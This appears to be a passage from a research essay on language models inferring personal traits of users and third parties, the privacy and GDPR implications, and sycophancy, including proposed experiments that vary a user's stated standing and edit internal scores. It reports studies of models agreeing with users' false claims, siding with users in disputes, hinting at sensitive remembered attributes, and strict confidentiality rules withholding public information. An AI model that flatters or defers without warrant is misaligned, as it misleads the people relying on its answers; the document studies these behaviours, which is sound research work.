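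Real interviews gave weaker results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Three language models read the transcripts and estimated each person's answers to a short personality questionnaire. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and the highest for a single question was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". Several correlations were negative.

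The scores were nevertheless very stable. When GPT-4o mini rated the same interviews three times, its conscientiousness scores had a reliability of 1.00, the maximum. Someone who checked a score by asking the model again would get the same answer and might wrongly take that as a sign of accuracy.

### From a correlation to a ranking

A correlation of 0.25 is hard to picture, but it can be turned into the chance of ranking two people correctly. Suppose the inferred and true scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. For two people picked at random:

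P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula above comes from comparing the difference between the two people's inferred scores with the difference between their true scores. These differences also have correlation r, and the ranking is correct when they have the same sign. After rescaling, we can treat them as the positions of a random point in a plane, measured along two directions at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The signs differ only when the point falls in one of two wedges, each with angle θ, which together cover θ/π of the circle. The chance of a correct order is therefore 1 − θ/π, which equals that formula.

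| Setting | Correlation | Chance of the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 50% |
| Peters and colleagues, ordinary assistant | 0.117 | 54% |
| Illustration | 0.17 | 55% |
| Peters and colleagues, getting to know the user | 0.218 | 57% |
| Zhu and colleagues, conscientiousness | 0.25 | 58% |
| Peters and colleagues, drawing out personality | 0.443 | 65% |
| Illustration | 0.5 | 67% |

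The chance also depends on how much the two people really differ. If their true scores are d standard deviations apart:

P(correct order) = Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

If a model's estimates of a trait have a correlation of 0.25 with people's actual scores, the model will correctly rank two people who are two standard deviations apart 64% of the time, and two who are half a standard deviation apart 54% of the time. Accountants who passed the same exams and the same job interview may well be closer together on the trait than two people picked at random.

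None of these studies asked a model to judge one person from another person's comparisons. In the message, the manager says outright that Ana is more careful than Ben, so the model doesn't have to guess her carefulness from the way she talks. The accuracy of the order then depends mostly on how well the manager knows the team. If the manager's impressions correlated at 0.5 with the team's actual carefulness, a model that copied them perfectly would still put one pair in three in the wrong order.

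### Why a weak profile can still matter

A correlation of 0.25 leaves 97% of the original uncertainty about an individual's trait, measured as a standard deviation, so the model's estimate for Dee would be hardly better than assuming she is average.

An employer with 10,000 applicants could find even a weak inference of carefulness worth using. Suppose the employer rejects the 1,000 applicants with the lowest inferred carefulness. If inferred and actual carefulness are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.25, about 190 of those rejected are among the 1,000 least careful applicants, compared with 100 if the employer had picked at random. The other 810 or so are not, and about 330 of them are more careful than the average applicant. An advertiser can profit in the same way from inferences that are better than chance across many people but unreliable for any particular person.

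Stable scores make this worse for people whom a model underrates. If several employers use the same model and it gives similar scores each time, they may all reject the same careful applicant. If each employer's filter made independent errors, an applicant whom one filter rejected would probably get past the next.

### What people expect and accept

People are poor at predicting what a model can infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (*Beyond PII*, 2025) showed 240 Americans short comments and asked which of eight attributes, such as age or income, a model could infer from each. The participants did only slightly better than chance. They then learned which attribute the comment gave away and tried to rewrite it to prevent the inference, but only 28% of their rewrites worked. ChatGPT's rewrites worked more often than the participants' did, while those from Rescriber, a tool built to remove personal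 information, worked less often.

Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but the least effective. Making details more general or ambiguous worked better. The comments were synthetic and concerned demographics, but the same problem could arise with comparisons. Paraphrasing a comparison as "Dee makes more slips than Cem" keeps the ranking of the two people, while generalizing it to "some of the team need more checking than others" removes it.

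Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of these inferences misrepresented them, and others were correct but the users didn't want the system to have or reveal that information. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences about them, but much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps doing so.

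The eighteen people were willing to share their chat histories, so they may be less worried about privacy than most. They were also looking at their own profiles, and Dee might be less curious about a profile that her manager's assistant had built without her.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 survey, found that people's acceptance of data use depended most on whether someone had asked them in advance and removed their personal information. The manager's message meets neither condition, since it names Dee and nobody asked her.

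### Assistants that remember

A remark about Dee can outlast the conversation if the assistant has a memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved from conversations with 80 users. It had saved 96% of them without an apparent request. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember", so they may have missed some. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in big career decisions. Most memories (84%) were based directly on what the user had said.

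Users can read and delete the memories ChatGPT saves in their accounts. If it saved a note that Dee was the least careful member of the team, the manager could delete it, but Dee could not.

Some of the disabled users in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) liked that an assistant remembered their needs and suggested accessible options without being asked. But information they had given for one purpose also came up in conversations where they had not chosen to share it.

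An assistant can also reveal what it remembers without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models memories about invented users. Some of these memories pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The models then replied to routine requests, such as one from a travel coordinator booking a hotel. In one example, the reply never mentioned diabetes but asked for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A second language model, acting as the recipient, tried to guess the sensitive attribute from each reply.

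| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferable, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferable, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

These figures overstate how much a single reply reveals. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, and the recipient had three guesses per reply. The rates for inferable attributes do subtract the lucky guesses the recipient made when the sensitive memories were absent.

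With the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never stated the attribute, but they still hinted at it. The audit plan could have the same problem. Even if it never mentions carefulness, putting a second checker next to Dee's name on every job would let her colleagues work out what the manager thinks of her.

### Safeguards and their limits

Few safeguards have much evidence behind them. Chen, Lu and colleagues counted 118 risks in the studies they reviewed. Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of these risks and had only proposed responses to another 70.

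Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Tracking Me!* that altering a user's text cut the accuracy of open models' inferences from about 50% to below 5%. But this result depends on adding text tuned to make a model refuse or answer wrongly, and the tuning requires access to the model's probabilities. Users of closed models can only rewrite their messages, which still lets the model guess. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite users' questions and found that over 94% of the rewrites prevented the sensitive inference while largely keeping the question's meaning.

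Both methods protect the writer. To protect the team, the manager could call its members A, B, C and D and put the names back into the finished plan. The provider would then hold no ranking of named people, although a job title or an unusual detail might still identify someone. The plan would still treat Dee the same way, so this limits her exposure but doesn't correct an unfair judgement.

**Limiting memory.** An assistant that saves nothing about third parties can't bring up the manager's opinion of Dee months later. But a written policy may not be enough. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks, yet Dash and colleagues found information in the law's most sensitive categories in 7% of memories. The true figure could be somewhat different because they labeled the memories with GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels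 only 74% of the time. A ban on sensitive categories probably wouldn't cover a note about carefulness anyway. Limiting memory also doesn't affect the conversation in which the manager makes the remark.

Monteiro and colleagues' tool showed what the model inferred and linked each inference to the messages behind it. A similar display could help the manager notice that Dee's low score comes from one bad week in March. But it would show Dee's profile to the manager and not to Dee, and a list of colleagues' supposed weaknesses could itself do harm. The displayed inferences may also differ from what the model uses to produce the plan.

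**Refusing level claims about third parties.** A model could repeat the manager's comparisons but decline to say how careful Dee is, because comparisons alone support no level claim. No study here tested this rule. The closest evidence comes from *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), in which an assistant in a shared virtual world had profiles of several people. Researchers asked it about one person while it was talking to another:

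| Instruction to the assistant | Revealed something the person had never said aloud | Answered from what the person had said aloud |
|---|---|---|
| None about privacy | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what people have said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Treat every profile as confidential | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict rule prevented most disclosures, but it also made the assistant withhold information that was already public. A rule about level claims would need to avoid the same problem. For example, if the manager has written that Dee is careful, the model should be able to repeat it.

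Such rules work only if a model can identify whose information is at stake. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older open models on 97 scenarios in which sharing something, such as a group photo, would expose several people. Six models scored over 90% when asked whether the information belonged to more than one person, but this is weak evidence of understanding because "yes" was always the right answer. Seven of the eight scored below 74% when they had to identify the other people affected.

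A refusal also controls only what the model states. Shrivastava and Holtzman found that models can encode rankings they decline to give, and the replies in *InferPriv* show that models can still hint at what they no longer state explicitly. Swapping Dee's name with a colleague's throughout the comparisons would show whether a rule protects her in practice.

### What EU law gives the person described

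The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, no matter who supplied it, so it protects Dee as well as the manager. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A stored carefulness score for a colleague is a clear case. The rules are harder to apply to a score that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply, because nobody can look it up or correct it.

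The exemption for purely personal or household activity would normally cover someone who complains to a chatbot about a sister, but not a manager planning an audit. It doesn't exempt the company that provides the chatbot.

The definition of personal data has no exception for opinions or guesses. In the *Nowak* case (2017), which concerned an earlier law with a similar definition, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a model's conclusion about Dee can be her personal data even if it is wrong. The court also ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive attribute gets the law's stricter protection for such attributes. A stored inference about Dee's health could therefore get this protection, even though the manager mentioned only her Thursdays.

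Zaman and Garimella, drawing on the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, argue that the regulation offers virtually no protection against inferred data. That seems too strong, given how broadly the court reads the definition, but the rights are certainly harder to use when the data is an inference:

| Right under the GDPR | Difficulty for Dee |
|---|---|
| To be informed when an organisation gets her data from someone else (Article 14) | There are exceptions, for example where informing her would take disproportionate effort |
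| To obtain a copy of her data (Article 15) | She has to know whom to ask, and the data sits among the manager's private conversations |
| To have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16) | It is hard to prove that an opinion about carefulness is inaccurate |
| To have data erased, or to object to its use (Articles 17 and 21) | Both rights have conditions and exceptions |
| Not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing (Article 22) | The manager may make the final decision |

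The right of access works in practice. Dash and colleagues obtained their ChatGPT data from users who had exercised this right to request their own records. On the rule in the last row, the court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An employer who always follows a model's ranking might therefore still be subject to the rule, even if a manager approves the result.

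The manager's consent does not count as Dee's. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications*, written in 2017 about a planned EU regulation, describes a similar case. Alice and Bob let their email provider analyse their messages, and Alice then writes to Bob about Carol, who has not consented. The assessment recommended considering an explicit rule to protect people like Carol. In 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the regulation, leaving such people to rely on the general rules.

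In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A company might struggle to give one if the result came from a language model whose internal scores nobody had examined. In November, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. Under that definition, a message about A, B, C and D might not be personal data for the chatbot's provider, but it would still be personal data for the manager, who knows that D is Dee.

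## Testing whether a user's inferred standing makes the model more agreeable

A model may agree more readily with a user who writes "I usually catch more errors than Ben" than with one who writes "Ben always catches what I miss". This difference may be reasonable rather than sycophantic, because people who make fewer mistakes deserve more trust. Researchers need to establish how much extra agreement the user's standing justifies before they can detect an excess.

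### When a model should give way

Suppose a purchase belongs in either December's or January's accounts. A model is 80% sure that the answer is December, and the user says January. If the user is right about such questions 70% of the time, and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule weighs the two answers like this:

December: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

January: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

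Confidence in December = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, a user says the answer is January instead, and only these two answers are possible. The model should switch if the user's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its original answer. If the user is right 70% of the time, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the user is right 90% of the time, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the model's answer and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for January, so the model's confidence in its original answer should fall to 31% and it should switch to January.

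If the user is right 70% of the time but the model's confidence still falls to 31%, the model may have overestimated the user's accuracy at 90% and then updated correctly. Or it may have estimated 70% and given the claim too much weight. Both errors produce more agreement than the evidence warrants, but correcting one would not correct the other. A model that estimates a user's accuracy at 70% when it is actually 90% makes the opposite mistake and keeps an answer it should abandon.

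A comparison with one colleague justifies only a small change. With the standard normal prior, "I usually get more of these right than Ben" puts the user 0.34 above average, whether "usually" counts as a single report or as three wins out of four. If an average colleague is right 70% of the time, the Rasch model gives these estimates:

| What the user says | User's estimated accuracy | Model's confidence in December |
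|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their record | 70% | 63% |
| "I usually get more of these right than Ben" | 77% | 55% |
| "Ben usually gets more of these right than I do" | 62% | 71% |
| "I get 90% of these right" (if true) | 90% | 31% |

The model should keep its answer in the first three cases. The two comparisons with Ben should lead to different answers only if the model's initial confidence is between 62% and 77%. If a model with 95% confidence switches to the user's answer when the user outperforms Ben but not when the user trails him, the user's standing has more influence than this calculation supports.

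### Whether sycophancy is a kind of updating

Two papers from October 2026 suggest different answers to whether models already weigh a user's claim by how reliable the user seems. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that giving in to a user's false claim is mostly an instance of models' broader tendency to revise their answers in light of whatever the prompt contains. They asked four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, questions the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer.

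The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt said its source had been more accurate in the past. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer, rather than the user, made little difference. That is hard to explain if the models were agreeing to win the user's approval.

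Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use this kind of gap to measure sycophancy. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome when nobody has given an opinion, when an unnamed third party has, and when the user has. If the user's opinion shifts the model's estimate more than the third party's does, they count the extra shift as sycophantic. This control is useful, but it assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger, and a user who is looking at a relevant record, such as a ledger, may well know more.

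In the other October paper, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models 42,000 factual questions with true and false claims from the user. The models' accuracy changed by at most 0.02 depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert, an expert in something else or not an expert. Statements about rank, such as "I will be evaluating your response", had just as little effect. These results are harder to explain as updating, because a model that weighed evidence well should trust an expert more than a novice.

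The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was false, this wording lowered accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. The drop looks like a response to being grouped with the user, because the word "we" adds no evidence for X. But a model could also have repeated X because it was the correct answer to the literal question, since the prompt had just stated what "we" think.

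Claiming expertise had little effect in an earlier study too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven small models with users who presented themselves as beginners, intermediates or authorities. The models agreed with the users' wrong answers 64% of the time on average when users gave only an opinion, and the claimed level changed any one model's rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for beginners and advanced users had a cosine similarity of 0.90. This doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that models don't encode the user's expertise, because a probe can often separate groups whose averages are close, and other layers may differ more.

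These results may differ because models discount users' claims about their own expertise, which anyone can make. The models Seo and colleagues tested were swayed much more by "An expert in this area said the answer is X" than by differences in the user's own credentials, and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also reports that models give heavy weight to the opinions of human experts. Shapira and colleagues also tested newer, more capable models and gave them explicit accuracy figures. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of cue on the same models.

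A model's own uncertainty also matters, as the calculation predicts. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a new wrong answer. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its repeated answers were all the same and 77% when they varied. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 22%. The researchers call switching after unanimous answers "pure sycophancy", but a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, so unanimity doesn't prove that the model had good reason to be certain.

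Guo and colleagues also report that models yield more to users who seem expert, but the prompts in that experiment attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. The result therefore concerns deference to cited experts rather than the effect of the user's own standing.

### What happens when a model knows its user

If inferred traits make models more agreeable, agreement should rise as a model learns more about its user. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026, first released in September 2025) with 38 American students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then explained political issues with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, from 1 to 4, and how accurately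 the model had guessed those views.

Adding the history had no significant effect by itself. But the models mirrored students more when they guessed the students' politics more accurately. For each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale, the match rose by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers did not alter the inferences, so something else about the students whose politics were easy to read could explain part of the link. The inferences also concerned the students' opinions, which a model could reflect without rating anyone's competence.

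A larger study from Meta used invented users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model that was talking to a particular persona. They counted how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that called for correction, and compared each kind of context with none:

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
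|---|---|
| Profile of the matching persona | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |
| Matching profile, then the maths, science and coding conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then the persona's own conversation | +3.53 |

The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

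Conversations with personal content raised agreement even when they came from a different persona. These conversations contain no correct information about the message's supposed author, so knowledge of that person can't be the whole cause. Personal talk may shift a model to a more supportive tone. Jain and colleagues found something similar when they asked models for advice on personal conflicts. Unrelated conversations with no details about the user raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

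However, a mismatched profile had almost no effect, so a profile's effect depends on whether it matches the message. This could be because the model adapts to the user it has inferred. It could also be because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit its persona, so a matching profile makes the claim look better founded.

Neither study isolates the effect of standing. The Meta team used "social authority" as one of seven tactics in its messages, but two automated judges agreed that the intended tactic was dominant in only 23% of 210 audited messages.

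### An experiment that varies only standing

The missing experiment would hold a user's claim fixed and change only how the user ranks against a colleague. Every message could contain the same question and the same opinion, "I think it's January", together with one of these sentences:

| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Ben and I share an office." | The effect of the opinion alone |
| "I usually get more of these right than Ben." | Higher standing |
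| "Ben usually gets more of these right than I do." | Lower standing |
| "Our manager's records show that I get more of these right than Ben." | Whether support from someone else adds weight |
| "I get 70% of these right." (or 90%) | The response to a stated level |
| "I usually run faster than Ben." | Whether irrelevant standing matters |

Another version of the test would attribute both the opinion and the record to Dee. If the model agrees with Dee more when she outperforms Ben, but agrees even more with a user who has the same record, then being the user increases agreement beyond the effect of competence. This version needs the usual precautions with names and wording.

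The test should use two-answer questions that range in difficulty, because the user's standing is likely to matter most when the model is unsure. The topic may also matter, since *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites a finding that models adopt wrong answers from self-described experts more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Before adding a user's opinion, researchers should ask each question repeatedly and check how often the model is right at each level of consistency in its answers. This gives a more realistic estimate of the model's confidence than whether its answers all agree.

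Half of the users' claims in the test should be true and half false. If all the claims are false, every user is always wrong, however good their stated record, and a model that sensibly trusts reliable people looks worse than one that ignores everybody. Shapira and colleagues make the related point that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available when the model answers, not on whether the claim turns out to be true. True claims are also needed to test whether low standing makes a model reject good corrections.

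The analysis is simplest in log-odds. If c is the model's confidence in its own answer and a is the accuracy of the user who contradicts it:

ln(new odds) = ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(a / (1 − a))

The gap between the responses to a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked user then depends only on their accuracies. It should be the same whether the model started at 60% or 95%, and whether the claim is true or false. For the estimated accuracies of 77% and 62%, the gap is 0.67.

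That benchmark depends heavily on how much people are assumed to differ. A prior three times as wide raises the gap to about 2.05. A safer approach is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, how often each user would be right. If its estimates are 75% and 65%, they justify a gap of 0.48. If its answers show a gap of 1.5, the model is deferring to higher-ranked users more than its own estimates support. If the gap in its answers is 0.48 but the users' real records are identical, the error lies in the estimates. The estimates a model states may differ from the ones it uses, so a close match is more informative than a small discrepancy.

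For longer answers, researchers could borrow the measure in *Pander Score* (2026), which tracks how much a model's expressed confidence in a fixed statement changes with the user's apparent stance. If confidence changes more with stance for users who outperform Ben, that would show an effect of standing.

Tests should measure praise separately from agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and flattery as three distinct behaviors. A model might agree more with high-ranking users and give more reassurance to low-ranking ones, and a single sycophancy score could miss both effects if they cancel out.

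The experiment has to be large because the effect may be small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 25% to 30%, it needs about 1,250 questions per condition. For a rise of two points, it needs about 7,500. Using the same questions in every condition and measuring probabilities instead of final answers both reduce these numbers.

### Editing the user's score

As with the audit plan, showing that an internal score carries the effect of standing requires editing the score itself.

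The direction to edit should come from comparing messages that all contain an opinion and differ only in who ranks higher. Comparing messages with and without an opinion would give a direction for the presence of an opinion. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used this second comparison in *THESIS-MoE* because they wanted to remove the opinion's effect altogether.

In messages where the user trails Ben, researchers would then replace the score with the average from messages where the user outperforms him. Dividing the rise in switching from this edit by the rise from changing the words gives the share of the effect that the score accounts for. The reverse edit should lower the switching rate for users who outperform Ben.

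Three checks would help rule out a general push towards agreement. The edit should change the model's estimate of how often the user is right, but have little effect on how the model treats an opinion attributed to Dee. It also shouldn't make the model more flattering. If agreement with Dee rises as much as agreement with the user, the edit has probably made the model easier for anyone to persuade.

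The closest precedent is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), which identifies directions for a model's assumptions about its user and changes sycophantic behaviour by steering along them. Those assumptions did not come from comparisons with a colleague, and the paper claims only that steering them changes the model's behaviour, not that they are beliefs. If the result in *When Truth Is Overridden* holds for comparisons, small models may show no effect of standing for an edit to explain.

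### When the user asks the model to judge a dispute

The user's inferred standing is harder to handle when the user asks who was right in a quarrel with Ben, because the user supplies all the facts and Ben can't reply.

Models often take the user's side in everyday conflicts. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Without any context, the models found no fault with the poster in 30% to 73% of answers, depending on the model. A memory profile of the user raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. How well a model understood the user's personality made no significant difference in the two models for which the researchers measured it.

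Reddit readers' verdicts are an imperfect standard. The researchers also used ChatGPT to rewrite the posts as shorter, more general scenarios, which may have removed details that made the person look bad. Finally, the experiment can't show whether the model sides with the user or is lenient towards everyone.

A model that sides with the user can reveal this by leaving out the other person's perspective. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to suggest considering that person's point of view. Researchers could count these mentions and suggestions in replies about Ben, even when the model gives no verdict.

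To measure siding directly, they can write one set of facts and tell it twice, with Ana as the user in one version and Ben in the other. Suppose the model sides with Ana 70% of the time when she is the user and 40% when Ben is. The calculation is the same as for a preference for the first name in a question:

gap + user effect = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

gap − user effect = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

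The user effect is 0.63 and the gap in Ana's favour is 0.22. If the facts favoured neither person, this model would side with the user 65% of the time. Repeating the test with users who perform better or worse than their colleague would show whether standing increases the user effect. Having an outsider describe the situation would show how the model judges the facts when neither person is the user.

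How much standing ought to matter depends on the subject of the dispute. A better record with accounts is relevant if Ana and Ben disagree about which month a purchase belongs in, but not if they disagree about who was rude in a meeting. If the record affects the model's answer about the meeting, that would suggest a halo effect.

Standing may also change how a model treats other evidence. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, gave six models a dispute in which a student and a professor each claimed that the other had struck first. When the student had a medical report, the models tended to protect the student. When the professor had the same report, that protection disappeared or reversed. The person with the report always had a bruised face, while the other claimed a broken foot without proof, so the injuries may account for part of the result. Neither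 person was the user, but the finding is a reason to vary standing and evidence together, because an experiment that varied only standing could find no average effect if standing helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Remedies and warranted deference

The simplest way to stop a model from following its user is to make it ignore what the user thinks, but this can make its answers less accurate. In the opening example, a model that stays 80% sure of December when a user with 90% accuracy disagrees will keep its answer, although the user is right in 69% of such disagreements.

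Some existing methods try to stop a user's stated belief from changing the model's answer. Hassani and colleagues edited three models for this purpose and removed up to 90% of the shift in answers. The edited models mostly kept their performance on mathematics problems but scored lower on a broad test of knowledge. Because the goal was to eliminate the shift entirely, full success would also remove deference to users who deserve it.

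Shapira and colleagues found that prompts warning against sycophancy made models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow experts, textbooks and tools. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in frontier models). In two small open models with billions of weights, the researchers removed 1,000 that supported sycophantic answers. The models then also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

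The same trade-off appears between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these are not error rates. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it hardly distinguishes between a user's unsupported opinion and a well-supported claim. Tests of a remedy for sycophancy should therefore report separate adoption rates for unsupported and well-supported claims.

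Training could aim for the right amount of updating instead. Atwell and colleagues rewarded models for giving probabilities consistent with their own earlier estimates, which reduced both sycophancy and reasoning errors. But their target leaves out the user's opinion, so it gives no weight to an expert's view or a novice's. Developers could add examples where the user's accuracy is known, in which the model should keep its answer if the user is right 70% of the time and switch if the user is right 90% of the time. The reward would then penalise updating too little as well as agreeing too much.

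Developers could also reduce inappropriate agreement by changing the instructions for automated graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders that either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or played it down. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points on average across 20 values that the researchers had chosen as likely to cause it. One grader rewarded replies that treated the user as the authority on "their own situation". That makes sense for the user's feelings but not for the tax treatment of an invoice, and developers could include this distinction in the grader's instructions. The team also found that people's preference for agreeable replies was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, so removing all agreeable replies from training data would also remove good examples.

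Changing the rewards may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In Cheng and Reshidi's theoretical model, a company wants its assistant to seem as reliable on every topic as on those it advertises. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, the company does best by moving some answers closer to what users expect, even though agreement isn't rewarded. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating instead. This could explain some sycophancy, but the theory doesn't show how much.

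Assistants could also adjust to the user's role. Guo and colleagues suggest that a tool for doctors should be open to correction, while one for patients should hold its position more firmly. Roles are only a rough guide, because a patient may be wrong about a diagnosis but right about when the pain started. Scoring the user's overall competence would miss that difference, as would ignoring competence.

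*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* proposes showing users what a model assumes about them and letting them change those assumptions. A user whom the model had wrongly rated below Ben could correct the rating. But a user who wanted more agreement could raise their rating just as easily, so the model would still need evidence of the user's record.
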